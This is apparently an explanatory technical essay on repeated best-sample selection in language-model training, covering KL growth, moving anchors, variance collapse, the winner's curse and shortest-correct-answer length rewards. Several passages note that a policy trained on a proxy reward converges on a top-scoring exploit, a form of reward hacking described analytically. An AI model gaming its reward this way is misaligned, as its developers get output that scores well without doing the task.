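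KL = ∫₀¹ N·uᴺ⁻¹ · [ln N + (N − 1) ln u] du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses the average of ln u under the new policy, which is −1/N. For N = 1,024, the KL divergence is 6.93 − 1.00, or about 5.9 *nats*, the unit used when the logarithm is natural. On a geometric average, outputs sampled from the new policy are about 377 times as probable under it as under the original policy.

The same training seems to change the policy much less when each round is measured from the latest anchor. One round of best-of-2 moves the policy by ln 2 − ½, or about 0.19 nats. Ten such rounds add up to 1.9 nats, only a third of the true KL divergence from the original model, because KL divergence is not additive across rounds. A developer who measures each round against the latest anchor sees 0.19 nats every time, while the divergence from the original model soon grows by almost 0.7 nats per round.

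The formula gives too high a figure when many outputs share a score. If a verifier returns only right or wrong and the original model is right one time in eight, the policy can move no further once it is always right. At that point it is ln 8, or about 2.1 nats, from the original model, and more rounds of training don't increase the distance.

### Fixed and moving anchors

To make a model follow this distribution, Sessa and colleagues combine two kinds of training. The model imitates the best of the anchor's samples, which encourages it to cover the whole range of good outputs. It also learns from its own samples by policy gradient, with a reward equal to the logarithm of p≤, the share of anchor outputs that score no higher than the sample. Imitation alone can spread the model's probability too widely, and the policy gradient alone can make its outputs too uniform. In their summarisation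 tests, an equal mixture matched the best-of-n distribution well on both counts.

The logarithm rewards avoiding bad outputs more than producing excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the 100th. The reward also depends only on rank, so an output that outscores the others by a wide margin gets no more than one that narrowly outscores them. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these features make the reward harder to exploit. They may help against exploits with inflated scores, but an exploit that ranks first still gets the highest reward.

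The researchers then compared fixed and moving anchors. They trained a T5 language model to summarise news articles from the XSum dataset, using a reward model that scored whether the article supported the summary. In some runs, the anchor stayed fixed and the model learned to match the anchor's best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 samples. In others, the model learned to match best-of-2 or best-of-4 samples, and they replaced the anchor with the current model every 1,000 steps.

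With a fixed anchor, the reward levelled off, soonest for best-of-4. The formula predicts this, because the target never moves and the model eventually reaches it. With a moving anchor, the reward kept rising, faster with best-of-4 than with best-of-2.

At the same KL divergence from the original model, both kinds of run ranked about equally well against the original's outputs. The moving anchor therefore took the model further from the original along much the same path. Developers using it don't have to choose a large n in advance, but they do have to decide when to stop. Reward scores alone aren't enough to make that decision. Human raters preferred ReST after one Grow step, although its reward was higher after two. The XSum comparison used only the reward model's scores.

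J-BOND, the practical version of the method, uses best-of-2 and moves the anchor gradually. In one test on Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the anchor's parameters moved 2% of the way towards the current model's at every step. Replacing the whole anchor every 50 steps gave the same reward but a larger KL divergence from the original model. J-BOND also earned more reward at a given KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning with any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1.

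### Where repeated selection ends

In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) prove that repeated best-of-n, with perfect imitation, converges to a policy that is in *Nash equilibrium* with a copy of itself. The equilibrium is for a game in which two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the average logarithm of the probability that its answer scores at least as high as its opponent's. In a Nash equilibrium, neither policy can increase its payoff by changing alone.

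The composition rule shows how training approaches this equilibrium. Below the maximum score, F is less than 1, so F to the power n^M shrinks to zero as the rounds continue. Eventually the policy produces only outputs with the highest possible score, which another policy can match but not beat. The score is still a proxy reward, though, so if an exploit has the highest score, the policy ends up producing only that exploit.

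Using the original model in every round can change where the process ends. In a second version, each new policy is a blend of the latest best-of-n distribution, the current policy and the original model. Yang and colleagues prove that, with suitable proportions, this version converges to an equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty for moving away from the original. A moving anchor does not keep drawing the policy back toward the original model in this way.

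The logarithm makes the game hard to solve, so the researchers replace it with a simpler one in which the payoff is the plain probability of winning. Without a penalty, repeated best-of-n converges to a policy that also solves the simpler game. With a small penalty, the solutions of the two games are almost the same. The researchers' algorithm, WIND, solves the simpler game with only two answers per prompt.

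They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, with a separate model judging which answer was better. They compared WIND with their own variant of J-BOND and with SPPO, another method in which a model competes against itself. The table shows scores after the first and third rounds on three tests. GSM8K contains school math problems, HellaSwag tests common sense, and MT-Bench is a chat test that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

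| Method | GSM8K | HellaSwag | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-BOND variant | 76.1 → 76.1 | 77.7 → 77.4 | 7.86 → 7.78 |
| SPPO | 75.4 → 74.9 | 79.8 → 80.9 | 8.03 → 7.91 |
| WIND | 75.8 → 77.2 | 78.7 → 79.3 | 7.99 → 8.20 |

WIND improved on all three tests, while the J-BOND variant improved on none. The changes are small, and three rounds are too few to show where any of the methods would end up. The theorem guarantees that the policy will win more often according to the reward it trains on, but not that it will score better on tests like these.

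### Why real runs stall

In theory, repeated selection should never make a model worse at finding correct answers. If the model solves a problem with probability p, it solves it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ after one round of best-of-n, which is at least as high. If the verifier returns only right or wrong, selection does not favor any correct solution over another, so their relative frequencies should stay the same.

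In real training, neither prediction holds reliably. Zeng, Huang and colleagues note in *B-STAR* (2024) that earlier methods of this kind stopped improving after three to five rounds. To find out why, they trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for nine rounds on MATH, a set of competition math problems. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions per problem, and the researchers kept the ones that passed a filter.

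They tracked exploration and exploitation. *Exploration* is the model's ability to produce varied correct solutions. They measured it by the share of problems with at least one correct solution among 32, the share with several different correct solutions, and the variety of equations in the correct ones. *Exploitation* is the reward's ability to pick out correct solutions. They measured it by checking whether the top-ranked solutions were all correct.

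When the filter checked only the final answer, the variety of equations fell sharply. The number of problems with several correct solutions rose at first and then declined. Exploitation kept improving on MATH, although the paper's abstract says it diminishes. The main problem was therefore that the model produced fewer new solutions.

Their later comparison of training methods, which drew 64 solutions per problem, shows what the narrowing cost. These are percentages of MATH test problems:

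| Training | Correct in one answer | At least 1 correct in 32 | At least 4 different correct in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 17.0 | 60.8 | 31.2 |
| Own solutions, checked by final answer | 23.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| Own solutions, checked by answer and steps | 23.2 | 62.6 | 39.2 |

With the answer-only filter, the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve fairly often. But it stopped solving some problems it had solved only rarely, so the share of problems with at least one correct solution fell below the level reached by training on human solutions alone.

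Finite samples probably explain part of this. A solution the model doesn't happen to write in one round is missing from the training set, so it becomes less likely in the next. The hidden digit in the cross-entropy example became permanent in the same way. Problems with no correct sample don't enter the training set, but training on easier problems still changes how the model approaches the unsolved ones, because the same parameters produce every answer.

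The last row adds a *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. The researchers used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution, so one bad step could give it a low score. Filtering this way preserved variety better than filtering by the final answer alone. They suggest that selecting only by the answer tends to keep similar lines of reasoning, while the finer scores favour good solutions of different kinds.

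### Adjusting the loop between rounds

Zeng and colleagues then designed B-STaR, a method that adjusts two settings before each round as the model changes. The first is the sampling *temperature*. Raising it makes the model's samples more varied but usually produces more mistakes. The second is the reward threshold that a solution has to clear to pass the filter.

The method chooses these settings with a *balance score*. For a problem with n selected solutions, of which n′ are correct and different from each other, the score is

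min(n′/n*, 1) · n′/n

The first factor rises with the number of correct solutions selected, up to a goal of n* (6 in the mathematics experiments), and the second falls as the share of wrong ones grows. Selecting two solutions, both correct, scores 0.33 because two are too few. Selecting all 64 when 16 are correct scores 0.25 because most are wrong. Selecting eight with six correct scores 0.75. The cap at n* stops easy problems from dominating the training set.

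Before each round, B-STaR tries a grid of temperatures and thresholds on 600 problems and uses the pair with the highest average balance score. The chosen temperature started at 0.5, rose to 1.1 by the fifth round, and stayed there apart from one dip. The model needed cautious sampling early on because it was often wrong, but lack of variety became the greater problem once it was often right. The threshold fell from 0 to −0.1 after the first round and stayed there. ReST, by contrast, raises its threshold as training on each batch proceeds.

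B-STaR raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH to 27.8%, compared with 24.4% for the next best method. The trained model solved 67.2% of problems at least once in 32 attempts, so single-answer accuracy rose without a loss of variety. On GSM8K, B-STaR reached 53.8%, compared with 46.8% for the next best method.

Using B-STaR's final settings from the start of training gave 18.2% on MATH and 40.4% on GSM8K, worse than the default settings. None of the other fixed settings tried in a grid search matched B-STaR either. This is good evidence that the settings need to change during training.

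Both adjustments seemed to help on MATH, where changing only the temperature gave 25.0% and changing only the threshold gave 24.6%. The evidence that the threshold helps is weaker on GSM8K, where changing only the temperature gave 53.1%, the same figure the paper's appendix gives for the full method.

The advantage was smaller with a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B. B-STaR reached 29.2% on MATH, against 28.2% for the best alternative. That difference is five of the test's 500 problems, which could easily be chance. But B-STaR was also about one point ahead on each of the three other tests, which makes a small real benefit more plausible.

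### What the rejected answers contribute

All these filters throw away the worst answers, whereas GRPO keeps them and trains the model to make them less likely. Xiong and colleagues compared the two approaches on mathematics problems with a right-or-wrong verifier, using four answers per problem and the same settings for most of the methods. RAFT trains the model to imitate the correct answers. RAFT++ adds a correction for slightly outdated samples and a cap on how far each answer can shift the policy. The table shows average accuracy over three sets of problems.

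| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 14.0 |
| RAFT | 49.9 | 26.3 |
| RAFT++ | 52.5 | 27.5 |
| Plain policy gradient | 52.9 | 23.4 |
| GRPO | 53.9 | 29.4 |

On the Qwen model, RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, achieved 95% of GRPO's improvement. The answers it rejected mattered more later in training, when RAFT++ had lost most of its entropy and its progress slowed.

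Making correct answers more likely affects the variety of a model's answers differently from making wrong answers less likely. Probabilities must sum to 1, so raising the probability of one correct answer takes probability away from all the others, including correct ones that the model hasn't sampled. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer frees probability for the others. RAFT++ makes only the first kind of update, while GRPO makes both.

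Training can also preserve entropy without rejected answers. Xiong and colleagues changed the cap in RAFT++ so that an answer's probability could rise further in one update than it could fall. This lets unlikely choices gain more probability. The LLaMA model's entropy stabilised, and its accuracy on the training problems ended higher than with the original RAFT++, even though it still learned only from correct answers. Loss of variety therefore seems to explain at least part of the slowdown.

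Rejected answers can also do harm. On the LLaMA model, the plain policy gradient, which trains on wrong answers as well as right ones, did worse than RAFT, which discards the wrong ones. The main cause was problems on which all four answers were wrong. The plain method gives each of those answers a reward of −1, so the update makes all four less likely without giving the model a correct answer to learn from. Such groups are common. A model that solves a problem one time in eight will get all four answers wrong 59% of the time. Removing these groups, as GRPO does automatically, improved the plain method more than any other single change.

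The researchers' own variant, Reinforce-Rej, uses the plain policy gradient but drops every problem on which the four answers are all right or all wrong. They report that it performs about as well as GRPO while staying closer to the original model. There is less evidence for this than for the other methods, because the researchers show only training curves for the LLaMA model and leave Reinforce-Rej out of the table of test accuracies.

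Learning from wrong answers slows the loss of variety but doesn't always prevent it, as Bagirov and colleagues found when they trained their coding model with GRPO.

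## Why can a best-sample target outrun what the model can produce?

Suppose a policy's scores on one prompt are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best score in a group of four is then, on average, 1.03 standard deviations above the policy's mean. The average rises to 1.42 for a group of eight, 1.77 for sixteen, and 3.24 for a thousand. Drawing more samples can therefore raise a best-sample target a long way without any change in the policy.

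A fresh sample beats the best of eight earlier samples with probability 1/9, because each of the nine is equally likely to score highest. This holds for any score distribution, provided the draws are independent, the policy is unchanged and scores never tie. By the same symmetry, the next group of eight has a one-half chance of beating the previous group's best. A tracking target that resets to the latest group's maximum is therefore demanding, but the policy still reaches it fairly often.

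### Records become rare

With a best-so-far target, every draw has to compete with all the earlier ones. The nth draw sets a record with probability 1/n, so the expected number of records in 1,000 draws is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000 ≈ 7.5

The first draw counts as a record. About 5.2 records come in the first hundred draws, but only 2.3 in the next nine hundred and 0.7 in the thousand after that.

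In training, those thousand draws might be 125 groups of eight. If a new record earns +1 and every other output earns −1, about five groups contain a +1. The other 120 provide no learning signal, even though the policy produces as many good outputs as before.

The wait for the next record also gets longer. After n draws, the chance that the next m contain no record is n/(n + m). An unchanged policy that has made 1,000 attempts has an even chance of needing more than 1,000 further attempts to set a new record. The average wait is infinite, because a few records are so high that the policy takes an extremely long time to beat them.

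The policy can recover if it improves, but it has to improve a lot. The best of 1,000 samples averages 3.24 standard deviations above the original mean. For one sample in ten to beat a target that high, the mean has to rise by almost two standard deviations with no loss of spread. Training on other prompts may achieve that, but the reward on this prompt can contribute very little.

This lack of reward arises because the record is used as a pass mark. If the reward were the score minus the old record, the record would be an ordinary baseline and cancel out of the expected gradient. Training on an imitation set also avoids the problem, because copying the record output makes it more probable even before the policy produces it again.

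### Rare outputs and lucky scores

A sample can score highest because the output is unusually good or because its score was lucky. If the tests are deterministic, a program that passes nine of them will pass the same nine when rerun. The policy may rarely write such a program, but the quality is real and the policy can learn from it. An output with a lucky score would do worse if it were scored again. Luck can enter because timings vary between runs, a model acting as judge can change its verdict, or a small set of test questions may happen to suit one answer.

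Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normal with equal variances. The best of eight samples then scores, on average, 1.42 standard deviations above the mean score, but only half of that margin comes from quality. If that sample is rescored with fresh noise, it averages 0.71 standard deviations above the mean and reaches its first score only about one time in five.

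The rule comes from animal breeding, where the *breeder's equation* predicts the offspring's lead over the average by multiplying the selected parents' lead by the share of variance that is heritable. In scoring, the corresponding share is the part of the variance that reflects real differences between samples. The rest of the selected samples' lead tends to disappear, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*.

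Noise does the most damage to a best-so-far target. In the same example, the highest score among 1,000 draws averages 3.24, while the highest true quality among them averages 2.29. The target is then typically higher than the true quality of anything the policy has written, and samples that beat it usually do so because noise raised their scores too.

The winner's curse is also worst when the candidates hardly differ in quality. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that real differences between candidates can only reduce the part of the winner's score that comes from chance. A policy is therefore most likely to set a target by luck when its outputs have become nearly identical in quality.

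### The winner's curse in a self-improvement loop

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in Qwen language models that rewrite their own instructions. The models' weights stay fixed, so this is not training, but the selection step is the same. In each round, the model writes four new versions of its instruction, scores them on a small set of questions, and adopts the best one if it beats the current version. A separate set of 600 questions, never used for selection, gives a better estimate of real accuracy.

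When the researchers used 16 questions to select a winner, it kept between 1% and 51% of its measured lead over the other candidates on held-out questions. A noise model based on the breeder's equation predicted the share of the lead that remained, with an average error of 0.06 using normal distributions and 0.03 using the observed distribution of real effects, across nine settings and various numbers of questions.

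The model also predicts how much the first adopted change overstates its gain. With 16 questions, the average prediction was 9.0 percentage points and the average result was 9.1. With 64 questions, the prediction was 3.8 and the result was 3.2, and with 256 they were 1.3 and 0.1. Predictions for individual settings were sometimes far off. In one setting with 16 questions, the model predicted an overstatement of 5.9 points, but the actual figure was 1.9.

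After 20 rounds on the same questions, the loops' selection scores exceeded their held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Large gains in the selection score therefore partly or wholly failed to carry over to new questions. On a task of sorting bank customers' queries, the selection score of the loops with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while their held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

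A selected instruction with a lucky score should also block later improvements, because every new candidate has to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*, and their data fit the idea. With 16 questions, changes that replaced an already selected instruction overstated their gains by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 points predicted by the model for fresh questions. When the score to beat already includes luck, new luck has less room to inflate the gain. But the researchers did not isolate the cause, and it is unclear whether lock-in reduced the loops' gains much. Drawing new questions every round, which stops old luck from carrying over, did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it.

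One reason may be that most later proposals were bad. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of new instructions improved on the current one, so an inflated bar mostly kept out harmful changes. The three stricter acceptance rules in the main study also did not beat the simple keep-if-better rule over whole runs.

Fresh measurements give a better estimate of how much a loop has gained. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. A trainer could likewise rescore a record output before using its score as a target, but this helps only if the second score has new errors. Rescoring with the same reward model won't fix an overrated output, because the model will overrate it by the same amount every time.

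### How repeated selection runs out of variance

When the policy learns from its selected samples instead of staying fixed, the simplest model with an exact answer treats its scores as normally distributed with standard deviation s. Each round keeps the top fraction q of a very large sample, then replaces the score distribution with a normal distribution that has the mean and variance of the kept scores. This is the cross-entropy method with a normal distribution, in the form that *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) describes, applied to the score itself.

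Let z be the cutoff, in standard deviations above the mean, and let φ(z) be the height of the standard normal curve there. One round raises the mean by i·s and shrinks the standard deviation to r·s, where

i = φ(z)/q and r = √(1 − i(i − z))

When the model keeps the top half, the first round gains i = 0.80 standard deviations and leaves r = 0.60 of the original spread. Compared with the first round, the second therefore gains 60% as much and the third 36% as much. The gains form a geometric series that sums to i/(1 − r), or about 2.0 initial standard deviations.

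| Fraction kept | Gain in first round | Spread left after first round | Total gain, unlimited rounds | Share of original outputs already above that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 1 in 45 |
| Quarter | 1.27 | 0.49 | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Tenth | 1.75 | 0.41 | 3.0 | 1 in 700 |
| Hundredth | 2.67 | 0.31 | 3.9 | 1 in 18,000 |

The last column shows that even with unlimited rounds of keeping the top half, the average output rises only to a level that one in 45 of the original outputs had already passed.

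Grahl, Minner and Rothlauf, in *An Analysis of Iterated Density Estimation and Sampling in the UMDAc Algorithm*, derived this limit for an optimiser that works the same way. On any slope that keeps rising, the total distance the algorithm can travel depends only on the percentage of samples it keeps. If the optimum is further away than that, the algorithm stops before reaching it. *GACEM* (2020) calls the original cross-entropy method "very greedy" because it drives its variance to zero, though this does no harm when the search has already found the one solution it needs.

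In this model, a best-so-far target would be out of reach almost immediately. The best of the first 1,000 draws is 3.24, which is higher than the policy's average can ever get by keeping the top half, quarter or tenth of samples. As the spread shrinks toward zero, the policy also stops producing the rare high samples that might have reached the target.

Selection alone slows the gains, but the hard limit comes from refitting a normal distribution to the winners each round. By the composition rule for best-of-n, ten rounds of best-of-2 with perfect imitation equal one round of best-of-1,024 and gain about 3.2 standard deviations. Twenty rounds gain about 4.9, and the total has no ceiling if the scores have none. With refitting, the total gain from best-of-2 can never exceed 3.24 standard deviations, because the winners have a longer upper tail than a normal curve with the same mean and variance,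 and each refit cuts that tail off.

Variance can also disappear because the policy has reached the top. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study a loop in which a user picks one of K samples, with probability proportional to e^r for a sample with reward r, and the next model imitates the picks perfectly. They prove that the average of e^r rises every round by at least

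(K − 1)/K · variance of e^r / highest possible e^r

A policy therefore needs varied outputs to improve quickly, and it hardly improves when they are all similar. Like repeated best-of-n, the loop ends with a policy that produces only top-scoring outputs and has no variance left.

Keeping old data slows the loss of variance but doesn't prevent it. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) analyses Gaussian models that train on the selected samples from every round so far. Earlier work had shown that a dataset growing this way keeps the variance above zero if no selection is applied. The paper proves that when each round selects the samples nearest a fixed ideal, the variance still shrinks to zero, but only as a power of the number of rounds. It vanishes much faster when the model trains on the newest samples alone. The proof assumes that the score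 has a peak and that the model starts near it, so it describes a policy closing in on one preferred kind of output and doesn't carry over directly to scores that can always go higher.

### What restores variance

The limit disappears if something adds new variety each round. If each round in the model that keeps the top half also adds variance equal to a tenth of the original variance, the standard deviation settles at 0.40 of its starting value, where the variance lost to selection equals the variance added. The mean then keeps rising by 0.32 original standard deviations per round as long as higher scores are possible. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) uses the mathematics of inherited traits to derive the same kind of steady state for image generators trained on their own selected pictures.

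*Estimation of distribution algorithms in logistics* (Grahl, 2007) reviews several remedies for search models based on the normal distribution that converge too early. One method keeps the variance from falling below 1. Another widens the distribution while the search is on a slope, where the best solutions lie ahead of the current samples, and stops widening it near a peak, where extra spread wastes samples.

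Language-model training can also keep outputs varied, for example by sampling at a higher temperature. Petersen and colleagues added a reward for entropy when they trained their formula-writing network on the top fraction of its samples. A developer can also mix in outputs from a reference model, a method Ferbach and colleagues analyse. If half of each round's training data comes from the reference model, no output's probability can fall below half its reference value, however often selection rejects it. The average reward stays above the reference model's, but the trained model never fully converges on the best outputs.

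Noise in the scores can increase the model's total improvement. Suppose half of the initial score variance is noise, the noise stays constant, and the model again keeps the top half by score. Selection is less accurate, so the model improves less in each early round, but selection also removes less of the true variance. By the seventh round, the model has gained 2.2 standard deviations of true quality, more than it ever could without noise. It is still improving, but real differences make up only about a fifth of the score variance, so about four-fifths of a best sample's lead is luck. This assumes a very large number of samples, since with few samples chance would also remove variance.

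*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) gives a more general condition. Self-training on corrupted selections still raises the true reward as long as the selection score stays positively correlated with it, in a precise sense, among the model's current outputs. If the correlation turns negative, the true reward can fall or oscillate.

Real training seems to fit the timing of the repeated-selection model, but timing alone is weak evidence because many processes slow down after a few rounds. In the model, four rounds deliver 87% to 97% of the total gain when each round keeps between half and a tenth of the samples. Zeng and colleagues note that earlier self-training methods levelled off after three to five rounds, and their own runs also lost variety.

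Real training will probably depart from this simplified model for several reasons. A gradient step moves a language model only part of the way towards its selected outputs. Training on one problem can make new solutions to another possible, which adds variance that a single-prompt formula leaves out. A language model's outputs also come in distinct kinds, such as different proofs of a theorem, and a normal curve can't represent a rare kind that scores far above the rest. But if the language model never samples that rare kind, training can erase it sooner than the formula predicts. The figures of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 therefore help explain why selection slows down, but they are poor forecasts of where a particular language model will stop.

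### Maximum, quantile or mean

How far the target sits ahead of the policy depends on the statistic used to set it. For normally distributed scores, the table gives the average target, in standard deviations above the policy's mean, and the chance that a fresh sample from the same policy beats it. The quantile is the score that the top quarter of the group reaches, which is the second-best of eight samples or the sixteenth-best of 64.

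| Statistic | Target, group of 8 | Chance of beating it | Target, group of 64 | Chance of beating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.42 | 11% | 2.34 | 1.5% |
| Top-quarter cutoff | 0.85 | 22% | 0.70 | 25% |
| Mean | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

A larger group makes the maximum harder to beat. The quantile levels off instead, and about a quarter of fresh samples beat it however large the group is. The maximum also varies the most between groups. In groups of eight, its standard deviation is 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the second-best score and 0.35 for the mean. If half of the score variance is noise, luck adds an average of 0.71 to the maximum in a group of eight, 0.43 to the second-best score, and nothing to the mean.

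A target set at the mean reward is steady and easy to reach, but it rewards many mediocre outputs and selects only weakly for excellent ones. When Petersen and colleagues trained a network to find the formula √x, the average reward of its top outputs levelled off early with an ordinary policy gradient but kept rising until the end of the run with a quantile-based objective.

A quantile is therefore the safer default for a reward threshold, because the policy can always reach it and a single outlier can move it only a little. The best percentile has to be found by experiment. In Ranked Reward's packing experiments, the 50th percentile did best or tied for best on the largest problems. But a quantile sets no fixed standard. If the whole policy gets worse, the cutoff falls too, and with a 75th-percentile cutoff, a quarter of the outputs still earn full reward.

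The maximum is still the better choice for a search like the one for the Erdős bound, where one success is enough even if the next 1,000 attempts all fall short of it.

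## What happens when the target is the shortest correct answer?

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at far greater length than the problem needs. A language model produces text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes computing time. A reward for correctness alone does not limit length, because a correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000. Training can lengthen outputs without making them more accurate. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO. Its average output on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 92.1%.

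Long answers are also wrong more often. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) drew ten answers to each of 150 problems and compared the right and wrong answers to problems that had both. The wrong answers were on average about 5,500 tokens longer with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 5,900 longer with a 7-billion-parameter one. This suggests that training could remove a lot of text without losing many correct answers. It doesn't prove that length causes errors, since a model may keep writing because it has already made a mistake.

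A single length limit would be too loose for arithmetic and too strict for an olympiad question. A target taken from the model's own shortest correct answer to each problem adjusts to the problem's difficulty without anyone having to set it by hand.

### The Kimi k1.5 length reward

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used an early reward of this kind to train its reasoning model Kimi k1.5. Take a group whose shortest output has length ℓ_min and whose longest has length ℓ_max. As Li and colleagues restate the formula, an output of length ℓ has the length score

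s = 0.5 − (ℓ − ℓ_min)/(ℓ_max − ℓ_min)

A correct answer receives its reward for being correct plus s multiplied by a fixed weight. A wrong answer receives s if s is negative and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the lengths in a group run from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, a correct answer scores +0.25 and a wrong one 0. At 4,000 tokens, both score −0.25. A wrong answer therefore never gets a bonus for being short, but it can lose points for being long.

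The two reference lengths come from all the outputs, so a wrong answer can set the minimum. The scale also adjusts to the group's range of lengths, so if every output has between 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, the longest still scores a full point less than the shortest.

Li and colleagues tried training with this reward and report that training collapsed. They blame the length term applied to wrong answers, but they left the results out of their comparison, so it is hard to tell whether the reward or their settings caused the failure.

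### ShorterBetter's sample optimal length

In ShorterBetter, the target comes only from correct answers. The *sample optimal length*, written L* here, is the length of the shortest correct answer in the group. If no answer is correct, L* is the average length of the whole group. The reward for an output of length ℓ is

r = α · (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) − β · |ℓ − L*|

The parameter α sets the reward for a correct answer, and β sets the penalty for each token of distance from the target length, L*. Yi and colleagues used α = 2 and β = 0.001 for their main model, with eight answers per problem. No correct answer can be shorter than L*, so a correct answer loses reward only for extra length. A wrong answer loses reward for being either longer or shorter than L*.

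The table shows an invented group with a target of 1,000 tokens. Its last column gives the advantage that GRPO calculates from these rewards.

| Answer | Length | Distance from target | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | 0 | 2.0 | +1.43 |
| Correct | 1,800 | 800 | 1.2 | +0.98 |
| Correct | 2,600 | 1,600 | 0.4 | +0.53 |
| Correct | 4,500 | 3,500 | −1.5 | −0.53 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 | −0.1 | +0.25 |
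| Wrong | 1,400 | 400 | −0.4 | +0.08 |
| Wrong | 3,000 | 2,000 | −2.0 | −0.81 |
| Wrong | 5,000 | 4,000 | −4.0 | −1.93 |

Training on this group makes two wrong answers more likely and one correct answer less likely. Each answer loses 0.001 points per token of distance from the target, and a correct answer gains 2 points, so a wrong answer outscores a correct one whenever the correct one is more than 2,000 tokens further from the target. With α = 1, which Yi and colleagues also tried, the difference only has to exceed 1,000 tokens.

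Wrong answers probably outscore right ones most often early in training, when lengths vary by thousands of tokens. Yi and colleagues found that output lengths moved closer to the target during training, mostly within the first 100 steps. Once all the answers to a problem are within 2,000 tokens of the target, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

The target also doesn't account for how often short answers fail. Suppose terse answers are right only one time in five, and four of the eight answers are terse. At least one of the four will be correct 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴), and its length will then become the target for the whole group. Yi and colleagues' ideal target is the shortest correct output that the model produces with at least some minimum probability. The target taken from samples has no minimum probability, so a single lucky guess can set it.

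L* tracks the model's own samples, so it can rise again if short answers stop being correct. But whenever the correct answers vary in length, the shortest one is shorter than average, so the reward keeps pushing the model toward shorter correct answers.

### What the shorter answers gained and lost

Yi and colleagues trained two Qwen models that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, using 40,000 mathematics problems. These are results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

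| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 36.7 | 53.3 | 11,382 | 5,288 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 66.3 | 75.9 | 7,414 | 2,580 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 52.0 | 50.7 | 7,762 | 3,410 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.3 | 68.6 | 1,528 | 567 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 68.3 | 63.1 | 2,126 | 535 |
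| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.6 | 49.5 | 8,683 | 5,228 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 85.4 | 79.9 | 3,841 | 1,318 |

Outputs became much shorter on every test. The larger accuracy losses were outside mathematics, on BIG-Bench Hard and HumanEval. The smaller model lost even more on HumanEval, falling from 72.0% to 62.8%. The reward never measured accuracy on these tasks, so training did not penalize the model when shorter outputs made it less accurate on them.

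The AIME gain is less certain than it looks. The model answered each problem once, and the scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that the test had 30 problems. If so, the trained model solved 16 and the original solved 11. Yi and colleagues also stopped every output at 16,000 tokens. The original model averaged 11,382 tokens, so it must have hit that limit more often than the trained one, and some of the gain may come from answers that now fit within it.

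In *LEAD*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) reran ShorterBetter and got worse results. They trained on 8,521 problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, and evaluated with a limit of about 32,000. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell from 68.2% to 60.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 51.9% to 46.7% for the smaller one. Every method they trained lost accuracy on the larger model, so the tight limit during training may explain part of the drop. But ShorterBetter lost more than their own method, which they trained under the same limit.

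Yi and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each sentence of the model's reasoning on MATH problems. As a share of the text, checking and correcting earlier steps fell by 14.1 percentage points and trying alternatives fell by 3.9, while steps that led directly to the final solution rose by 15.6. These figures are rough because the labelling instructions printed in the paper pair several category names with the wrong definitions.

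Yi and colleagues regard this as more confident reasoning. They also show that the model wrote less after first reaching the correct answer, but they measured this only on problems that both versions of the model solved, where further checking is wasted by definition. The comparison leaves out cases where a check would have caught a mistake, which matter most for judging what was lost.

### Taking the average instead of the minimum

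LEAD, Wei and colleagues' own method, uses the average length of the correct answers as its target, with a minimum of 1,000 tokens. The length reward is 1 at the target and falls steadily to −1 as an output gets longer or shorter. A correct answer can therefore lose reward for being too short. Wei and colleagues argue that a very short correct answer is often a guess or a shortcut.

A target set at the average length of correct answers can still shorten outputs, because wrong answers tend to be longer. This effect weakens as the model solves more problems. In one run, the average target fell from 2,628 tokens in the first ten steps to 1,868 after about fifty, then hardly changed for the next 400.

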